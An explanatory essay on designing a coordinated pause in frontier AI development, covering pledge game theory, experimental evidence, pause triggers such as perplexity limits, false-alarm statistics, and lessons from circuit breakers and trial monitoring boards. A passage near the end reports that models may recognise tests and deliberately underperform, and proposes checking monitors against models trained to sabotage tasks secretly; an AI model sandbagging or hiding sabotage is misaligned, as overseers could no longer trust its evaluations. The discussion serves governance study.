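Developers could avoid the circularity if each named the longest pause it would accept and all paused for the shortest length named. If four developers name eight, six, six and two weeks, all four pause for two weeks. A developer that names a shorter pause than the others also shortens its rivals' pause, so it gains no lead over them. If each has one preferred length for a common pause, none gains by naming another. However, the least willing developer sets the length for everyone, and any developer can veto the pause by naming zero.

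### Secret cheating

So far, every signer has kept its word. A developer might instead sign the four-firm pledge and continue training in secret. It would get 5 while the others paused, compared with 3 for complying. If q is the chance that someone detects the breach and P is the penalty, cheating is worth 5 − qP on average. Complying therefore pays only if

q × P ≥ 2

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 4, which is more than the 3 a developer gains from the whole pause. With a 10% chance, it must be at least 20. Better inspection reduces the penalty needed, and signatories may find it easier to agree on inspectors than on ruinous fines.

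Inspectors may also accuse a company that has done nothing wrong. A penalty deters cheating only to the extent that cheating raises a company's chance of being penalized, so a 10% chance of a false accusation halves the deterrent value of a 20% detection rate. With a 50% detection rate, the same chance of a false accusation raises the necessary penalty from 4 to 5.

The other signatories could punish a breach by going back to racing, but only if they discover it in time. This example assumes that payoffs build up evenly over the pause. If the others discover the breach and resume racing immediately, the cheat gains nothing, so a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If they discover it halfway through, the cheat keeps 2.5, and detection has to be at least 80% likely. If they discover it more than 60% of the way through, the cheat has gained more than the 3 it would have got by complying,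 so even certain detection won't deter it. A short pause therefore needs almost continuous monitoring, or a separate penalty that signatories can impose afterwards.

### Experiments with refunds and bonuses

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how people behave under rules like these. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put undergraduates at Purdue University into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to fund a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. The group had to contribute 300 experimental dollars in total, and students could see the running total. If the total fell short, they got their money back.

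With refunds alone, groups funded 43.5% of projects, although every project was worth more than it cost. A bonus of 20% on contributions to failed projects raised the success rate to 60.5%. When the researchers paid the bonus only on contributions made in the first minute, the rate was 67%, but the difference from the ordinary bonus could easily have been chance. The early bonus cost less because fewer contributions qualified.

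Timing explains part of the result. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered. With a bonus available throughout, students often waited, and groups sometimes fell just short after a rush in the last few seconds. Under all three rules, groups also succeeded less often over repeated rounds, as students increasingly held back until the end. Rival developers waiting for one another to sign could have the same problem.

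A later experiment is closer to the case in which three of four developers are enough. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a study of property sales that need several owners to accept, where an owner who holds out can earn more than those who sell. In the second half of the sessions, groups with a refund bonus met the threshold nearly twice as often as those without, and owners made 35% more sales in total. Tabarrok, who devised the bonus, helped run both experiments, so independent tests would be valuable.

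Refunds without a bonus seem to be less effective than refunds with one. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised average contributions only weakly compared with no refunds. The game also rewarded contributions that fell short of the threshold, so it differs from a pledge that achieves nothing until enough parties join. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that protection against wasted effort is enough by itself.

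### Experiments with a shared danger

In the crowdfunding experiments, a failed group loses only the chance of a gain. Supporters of a slowdown want to prevent a disaster. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tried to reproduce that situation in the laboratory in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Six players started with €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them. In each round a player could give nothing, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

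Most groups missed the target. At a 10% or 50% risk, players had little or no reason to contribute. A player who gave a fair share of €20 could expect to keep €20, while one who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk and €20 at a 50% risk. At a 90% risk that figure fell to €4, which gave every player a strong interest in the group's success, yet only about half the groups reached the target. A shared belief that disaster is likely may therefore not be enough to sustain a pause.

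In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied how much players knew about the danger. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy and contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. In the basic version, a group that contributed fewer than 150 chips suffered a "catastrophe" that cost each member €15. Before choosing, students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

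When students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. Whether they also knew the size of the loss made no significant difference. In the other 20 groups, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set it after students had contributed. None of these groups avoided catastrophe. In 16 of them, students contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and in the other four its probability was at least 80%.

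The payoffs explain most of this difference. When the threshold was known to be 150, a student whose nine partners had each given 15 chips could spend €6 to reach it and avoid losing €15. When the threshold was uncertain, an extra chip above 100 reduced the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. It was worth about €0.20 to the student who bought it, including the ordinary €0.05 return, and about €2 to the whole group. Buying a chip for €1 therefore helped the group but lost the student money, which again made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

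Students were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged, and when the size of the loss was uncertain as well, 75% did. Students had made similar pledges in all versions, so the pledges were a poor guide to who would keep them.

Other experiments had similar results. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) found that all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and that uncertainty about it generally hurt cooperation. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg) found that cooperation depends on whether the uncertainty is below or above a dividing line, so slightly reducing the uncertainty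 could matter a great deal near that line and very little far from it. The experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be before people lose control of it, or whether there is a sharp threshold. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threat of disaster is enough to enforce an agreement when the parties know where disaster begins and have much to gain by avoiding it. AI developers can't count on that, but they can write a known threshold into a contract, such as four signatures by a certain date. Each developer can then tell whether its participation is decisive, even though the danger remains uncertain.

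### What students cannot show about companies

These experiments show that small rule changes can greatly alter behaviour, but their success rates don't predict how AI companies would behave. Students in the crowdfunding experiment earned about $26 each. They had equal power, had no shareholders to answer to, and could see exactly how much their group had contributed. Because the researchers set the payoffs, they knew that cooperation would benefit the group. A developer may believe that a pause would do more harm than good, and a refund rule would not change that belief.

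Having so few developers could help or hurt a collective pledge. Four companies can talk for months, and each knows that its refusal matters. But a single defection does more damage. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, two students out of 200 gave far less than they had promised, and each caused the failure of a group that would otherwise have succeeded. A larger group can make up for one missing member if the others each contribute a little extra. If one of four developers secretly races, extra restraint by the other three may only increase its lead.

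Companies also act through executives, who may lose their jobs if a pause goes badly. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) studied players who decided on behalf of a group and faced re-election. Groups chose representatives who pressured others to cooperate. A board might likewise prefer a chief executive who extracts concessions from rivals over one who signs a pledge before they do.

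Talking with rivals may help developers that already want to cooperate. In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players improved outcomes but did not sway genuine free riders. Joint statements by company leaders may likewise reassure a hesitant developer, but they are unlikely to restrain one that wants the lead.

### Drafting the condition

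A conditional pledge has to specify which developers must sign before it takes effect. Requiring only a set number of signatures treats all developers alike, though a pause may be pointless without the leader and workable without a company a year behind. Drafters could name two or three developers whose signatures are essential and require any one or two of the rest. The longer the pause, the more companies it has to include, because those left out have more time to catch up.

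Drafters can also weaken the veto without giving an outsider the full reward for racing. For example, the contract could set a full pause if all four developers sign and a pause half as long if only three do. If payoffs shrink in proportion to the pause's length, an outsider would get 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 it would get by joining. The three signers would get 0.5 each, which is still better than nothing. Signing is then never worse than refusing, whatever the others do. With these payoffs, the shorter pause works if it lasts at most 60% of the full length. This approach fails if a three-firm pause leaves its members worse off than racing, as in the −1 version.

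Another option is to penalize developers that stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that did not take part. Each country then had reason to join once it expected others to do so. In the four-developer example, the penalty would have to exceed 2 for joining to be the better choice. Large customers might impose such a penalty by buying only from signatories, though lawyers would have to check both the boycott and the pledge against competition law.

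The pledge also needs a deadline. Without one, a company can take credit for a promise that never comes into force, and each can wait for the others indefinitely. Drafters must also decide whether to publish signatures as they arrive. The crowdfunding results are a reason to do so, because early contributions encouraged later ones. But where three signatures are enough, the last developer could then see that it can safely stay out. An independent agent could instead hold the signatures in confidence until the deadline, with no withdrawals allowed, and then publish them all at once. If drafters publish early, they could reward early signers with a say in choosing the inspectors.

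The hardest clause to write covers a developer that leaves. If the pause continues without it, the leaver gets 5 and the others drop to 1, so the contract rewards whoever leaves first. If one departure ends the pause for everyone, the leaver gains no lead, but a single quarrel, takeover or court order can end the agreement. A notice period is a compromise. The departing developer would stay bound for, say, 60 days, and the others could then decide whether to continue the pause or restart on the day it does. Inspectors would need access until the notice expired, since a company that has announced its departure has more reason than before to start early. Each signatory could also put down a deposit when it signs, which it would lose if it raced before its notice ran out. By the earlier arithmetic, if inspectors had an even chance of catching such a breach, the deposit would have to be worth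 at least 4, or twice what the developer stood to gain.

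## Setting shared thresholds that start and end a pause

A conditional pledge also needs rules for when the pause starts and ends. When Anthropic raised the idea of a verified pause in June 2026, it said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The trigger is easier to write than the condition for lifting the pause, because one test result can show that a model is dangerous but no test yet shows that a model is safe.

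### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

Felstead considers *Coordinated pausing* the most developed proposal. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published it in 2023. Under the proposal, developers first test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model shows one, its developer pauses further work on it, and other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

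Suppose one company's new model breaks into a well-defended test network without help. The company stops developing it and tells its rivals. A rival with a model of about the same ability stops too. A company with much weaker models has nothing similar to stop, so it can catch up during the pause, but it must also stop when its models reach the same level. The scheme works more like a temporary cap on ability than a general halt, and it depends heavily on how the developers define "similar". A common test score would be a clearer definition than resemblance in design, which each company could dispute.

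Alaga and Schuett describe versions of coordinated pausing that differ in how firmly they bind developers. In the loosest, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. Developers could instead promise one another to stop, or each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. In the strictest version, the law requires developers to pause. A voluntary scheme could start soonest, but a company that doubts a test result can ignore it. A law would bind even companies that would never sign an agreement. Direct agreements between rivals carry the most risk under competition law. The LessWrong post *response to coordinated pausing* praises the paper as practical but argues that the case for the scheme's feasibility needs more work.

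### Four kinds of trigger

Alaga and Schuett's trigger is a capability score, as are most triggers in companies' own safety policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes these policies as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do X, the developer must have protection Y in place, and will delay if necessary. A capability trigger can start a pause before anyone is harmed, but the test is usually a stand-in for the real danger. For example, nobody can safely check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so researchers may test whether the model helps amateurs pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). Karnofsky suggests adding much harder "limit evals", such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making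 the weapon. These would be slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use them once a model had passed the cheaper tests.

Developers also can't run such tests constantly, so a model may cross a threshold between tests. The trigger should therefore be below the dangerous level by at least as much as a model could improve before its next test. The computing power used in training is easier to track, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes blocking any training run above a critical amount. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as a measure that can be unreliable, and notes that a model trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

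An incident is harder to dispute than a score, and incidents prompted OpenAI's own stops in 2026. But a pause triggered by an incident may begin after the harm has happened, and the company with the best monitoring will find the most incidents. If one report would stop every developer, each would have a reason not to look too closely for incidents. Amodei wants the law to require companies to disclose serious incidents, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A joint agreement would need the same requirement, and a definition of "serious" settled in advance.

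A trigger could also depend on the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". A rate trigger addresses self-improvement directly and doesn't require guessing which dangerous ability will appear next. But rates are difficult to measure. If the rule were to pause whenever progress was more than twice as fast as in an earlier period, Anthropic could have been above or below that threshold, because METR's estimate for the company ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Measuring a rate also takes several models and several months, which is too slow to catch a sudden jump.

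The remaining option is to pause when safeguards lag behind capability. Amodei prefers this kind of rule and, according to Diario TI, wants a qualified agency to set the levels. This option fits the purpose of a pause best, because a developer whose safeguards keep up never has to stop. But it requires measuring both capability and safety, and there is no accepted way to determine how much monitoring must improve to offset, for example, a doubling in a model's hacking skill.

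The AI coding company Magic avoids that comparison in its policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. If its models exceed set scores on performance benchmarks before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic will halt development until the tests are ready. An outsider could check both conditions.

### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a capability measure that isn't tied to any particular danger. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

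log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. For example, if a model gave the four correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is about 2.24. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

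Pachocki published log-perplexity scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The other columns below convert these scores, assuming natural logarithms because he doesn't name the base. The last column is a geometric average.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
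| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

He argues for a perplexity limit on the grounds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as prediction improves, so tests for known dangers may miss them. He doesn't know what abilities the next range of perplexity will bring, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also fears that AI models could soon discover much better methods of pre-training, perhaps as early as 2027, faster than researchers can improve monitoring. A perplexity limit would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done. It is also practical, because developers can track prediction error during pre-training and stop a run before it crosses the limit.

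Developers would promise not to pass a first limit until they could understand and monitor models well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then set further limits. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, points out that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is an obvious candidate for the first limit, but Pachocki does not propose it.

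Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because developers use different test texts and training data and divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 200, but one might divide it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities would be 0.80 and 1.00, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and the first OpenAI models to score below 0.8. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring error per byte of text, which would give both models the same score.

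Microsoft has also shown that a direct comparison is possible. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokens. But Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use the test, and a joint agreement could hardly depend on code that one signatory owns.

Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about and misses improvements made after pre-training. The second problem is serious for a pause. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that time through later training and models that reason before answering. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

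The last weakness is that some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows what it is. If the floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further improvement of only 0.05 would remove half of the rest. Later limits might therefore need to be much closer together than earlier ones.

Despite these weaknesses, perplexity can signal a stronger base model before anyone knows what that model can do, but it needs to be paired with tests of the finished model, as Pachocki intends. Anthropic prefers capability tests, according to thezvi, but has not named a specific alternative measure.

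### Limits relative to people

Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argue in their OpenAI essay that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned model if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

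One proposal is to set the thresholds using perplexity along with other evaluations. But perplexity alone can't measure the gap between models and people, because a score for predicting code doesn't show how a model compares with a programmer. The drafters would also have to decide which people to compare the model with. It may surpass an average adult long before it surpasses the best specialists, or a team of specialists who use AI. It may also be far ahead of everyone in mathematics but behind people in other fields, so a single limit could be too strict for one ability and too loose for another.

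If the limit rises with human ability, and people become more capable mainly by relying on AI models, then better models could raise the limit that is supposed to restrain them, even if nobody understands those models any better. One solution would be to measure how well people can check a model's work without help from that model.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance, or what would follow a breach. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). For now, the proposal gives drafters a reason for a pause and a subject for the first test, but no trigger they could put into an agreement.

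### False alarms and missed dangers

A shared trigger exposes each company to mistakes in everyone else's tests. Suppose five developers each run four tests a year, no model they test is dangerous, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly finding that one is. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

The group would therefore stop by mistake about one year in three. Clinical trials have a similar problem, because each look at the data is another chance to stop by mistake.

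Developers could reduce false alarms by raising the score that triggers a pause, but they would then miss more of the dangerous models. To see how quickly the misses increase, suppose that safe models' test scores follow a bell curve and dangerous models' scores follow the same curve, shifted up by three standard deviations.

| False-positive rate per test | Chance of a false alarm in a year of 20 tests | Chance that a test misses a dangerous model |
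|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 9% |
| 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 54% |

Reducing false alarms to one year in 50 would mean missing more than half of the dangerous models. With a less accurate test, the trade-off would be worse.

Retesting is a better solution. If a pause requires positive results on two independent tests, each with a 2% false-positive rate, the chance of a false alarm in a year falls to 0.8%. The chance of missing a dangerous model rises from 17% to 31%, which is still slightly lower than for a single test with a 0.5% false-positive rate. But the second test must use different tasks, because a badly designed task will produce the same mistake twice.

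Even a fairly accurate trigger may produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. At the 2% setting, about 69% of alarms are real if one model in 20 is dangerous, but only about 17% if one in 200 is. Companies might then start to assume every alarm is false.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long it takes to clear. Twenty tests a year, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, produce 0.4 false alarms a year on average. If each takes three weeks to investigate, each affected company loses little more than a week a year, which may be acceptable if fewer dangers are missed. If each takes six months, the loss averages ten weeks a year, and companies will probably want to leave the agreement. Drafters could let the first alarm start a short pause automatically and require a second test to extend it.

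### When work may resume

A condition for ending a pause is harder to write than one for starting it, because it requires evidence that something will not happen. A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can, but a model that fails a hundred times might still succeed with better instructions or tools. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst risks.

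Even realistic tests need many trials to show that failures are rare. If a model behaves safely in all of n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

A condition that requires improvement can be especially hard to test. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1% of dangerous requests, and its developer may resume work once it has halved that rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting such a change with 80% reliability takes about 3,679 prompts for each version of the model. HarmBench, a widely cited set of 400 prompts, would detect it only 18.7% of the time. Some sets that are too small to detect this change are still large enough to show that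 one model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Drafters should therefore usually set a maximum rate instead of requiring a percentage improvement.

Pachocki's condition also depends on researchers inventing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and nobody can say when they will. His proposal doesn't specify how to measure that milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A testable version could specify a result instead of a technique. For example, researchers might train models to sabotage tasks secretly and require monitors to catch a set share of those models.

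A pause may need to last longer than a developer's lead over its rivals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this problem mathematically. In its model, a pause succeeds only if it starts before the risk exceeds an agreed ceiling, lasts long enough to make later development safe, and ends before the developer's lead runs out. If resumed work would otherwise reach four times the permitted risk, and every six months of safety research halves that risk, the pause must last a year. In one case in the paper, even an immediate pause would need to last 35.5 months, but the lead allowed only 12. A joint pause gives developers more time because their closest rivals also stop, but developers outside the agreement could still catch up.

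The condition therefore has to specify what happens if time runs out. If work resumes automatically on a fixed date, a company can just wait. If the pause continues until every model passes, it may never end, and signatories may leave. Anthropic's delay to pre-training falls between these options, with a minimum length and a review in January, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides whether its safeguards are adequate. A joint agreement could keep the minimum length and the review date, but write down the test in advance and have someone other than the paused company apply it.

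### Gamed and outgrown tests

Developers have opposite incentives at the start and end of a pause. Near the threshold that starts a pause, a company benefits if its model looks weak, so it could give the model poor instructions or withhold useful tools during testing. Outside testers can counter this by working hard to bring out the model's full ability. If the threshold is a perplexity limit, the company could stop pre-training just short of it and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. During a pause, the company benefits if its model looks safe, and it may train the model on questions similar to those in the test for ending the pause. Outside testers can counter this by keeping their questions secret.

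Models may also distort test results. Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. If a model can deliberately underperform, every claim about its capabilities contains an error that nobody can measure, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). The safety case discussed there therefore uses controls that don't depend on the model's capabilities, such as physical safeguards and checks on the code it produces. A condition for lifting a pause could require such controls as well as good test results.

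Even a test run honestly can become outdated. Pachocki notes that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period. A pause threshold based on an outdated test would stop every new model, including harmless ones, and signatories would soon ignore it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), experts have not reached consensus on how to keep capability tests valid as models advance.

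Signatories will therefore have to replace their tests, but each replacement is a chance to weaken them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds while designing a test rather than debating them during the evaluation. Signatories could follow this advice by changing tests only on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and judging any current pause by the version of the test that started it. If a new test revealed a danger that the old one had missed, it would start a separate pause with its own condition for ending.

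## Stock-market circuit breakers and clinical trial boards as templates

Stock exchanges and medical researchers have spent decades writing rules for when to stop, and have rewritten several that failed. Exchanges halt trading when share prices fall by a set percentage. In many drug trials, an independent board reviews early results and can recommend stopping. Drafters of an AI pause can borrow from both, but some of these rules depend on an exchange or a comparison group, which AI developers don't have.

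### How the US circuit breaker works

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls too far below its previous close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time stops trading for the rest of the day.

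No official has to decide on the day whether to halt trading. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains that a shared computer system tracks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a set level. The group consisted of the exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms. The SEC had asked for a study of four halts in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 drove share prices down. The table gives the index's falls from the previous close.

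| Date | Trading halted at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

All four were 7% halts, since the index never fell by 13%. On 16 March it was down 7% one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on time. The futures exchange CME doesn't receive the automatic alert, so its staff halted trading by hand about a minute after each breach. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

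The exchanges took several attempts to find these levels. They created the first breaker after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, and set its triggers in index points. The lower trigger, 250 points, then equalled a 12% fall. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but that was a fall of only 4.5% when the breaker first operated, on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell so quickly to the second trigger that the market closed early. SEC staff concluded that the triggers were far too low.

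The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, with the lowest trigger at 10%. They lowered it to 7% after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a halt. Fixed test scores for triggering an AI pause could become outdated in the same way, which is another reason to review them on set dates.

### Whether halts calm a market

A trading halt is supposed to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. But investors who expect one may sell while they still can, pushing prices towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

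*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the magnet effect. During a halt, investors can't sell if bad news arrives, so shares become riskier to hold as a halt approaches. Prices then have to fall further before anyone will buy, which makes the halt more likely. The researchers compared the model with trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Prices became more volatile as the market neared a trigger, and the volatility grew faster the closer it came (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). This fits the magnet effect, though bad news can also push prices towards a trigger and make them volatile at the same time.

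The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It points out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and fell past 7% on the four halt days without reaching 13%. This is weak evidence, because we can learn little about how fast prices fell from where they stopped. The group also concluded that the halts had calmed trading, with volatility returning to about its January level. Its detailed analysis supports a weaker claim, that volatility in most shares settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring.

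The exchanges were judging their own rule, as was their trade association, the World Federation of Exchanges, whose press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, also reports favourable results from March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found a more mixed effect. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after trading resumed, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" and would probably have been fine without the halts. Four halts in ten days are too few to establish whether circuit breakers calm markets.

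What a trigger measures may matter as much as the level at which it is set. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect. Chen similarly wants regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, since a large fall can be a reasonable response to bad news.

### China's four-day experiment

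China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33, so investors had about six minutes to trade in between.

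On 7 January, trading stopped at about 9:42 a.m., and when it resumed the index took one minute to reach a 7% loss, according to DW. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the market was open for only 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that night, and shares in Shanghai rose about 2% the next day.

Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the triggers for China's circuit breaker were too low and too close together. Share prices were already so volatile that the rule would have halted trading 20 times in the summer of 2015, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland institute. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, so investors had good reason to sell immediately.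 The US breaker had a similar fault in 1997.

The breaker probably didn't cause the whole slump. The regulator denied it was the main cause, and BOFIT notes that a ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. But the regulator accepted that the breaker had done more harm than good. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* likewise found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new prices and contributed to volatility.

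### Who watches a clinical trial

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients receive a new treatment and which receive a placebo or the usual treatment. Many trials are also blinded, so patients and doctors don't know who received what. Somebody still has to check whether the treatment is killing people, and this is the job of a data and safety monitoring board, also called a data monitoring committee.

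A clinical trial board usually has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and meets once or twice a year, according to *Interim Monitoring*, a University of Washington statistics lecture. Some boards are broader, such as the one for a Scandinavian trial of treatments for broken arms, which includes a patient representative and a nurse, according to *Surgical versus non-surgical treatment of humeral SHAFT fractures*.

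Board members are often the only people who can compare the treatment groups while a trial is under way, as Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* explains. *Frailty-adjusted therapy in Transplant Non-Eligible patients with newly diagnosed Multiple Myeloma* sets out the plan for a British cancer trial in which only the board and two statisticians may see the unblinded results of the second interim analysis. This secrecy protects the trial because doctors who repeatedly see interim results may change how they behave, even when the differences are not significant, as Pocock (1978) warned in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

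The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, decides whether to follow the board's recommendations. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) reports that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the board as an independent body, convened by the sponsor, that may recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial. Sponsors almost always accept the recommendation, according to the University of Washington lecture. FDA regulations require a board in only one narrow class of studies, as Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes, so most sponsors that appoint one do so without a specific legal duty.

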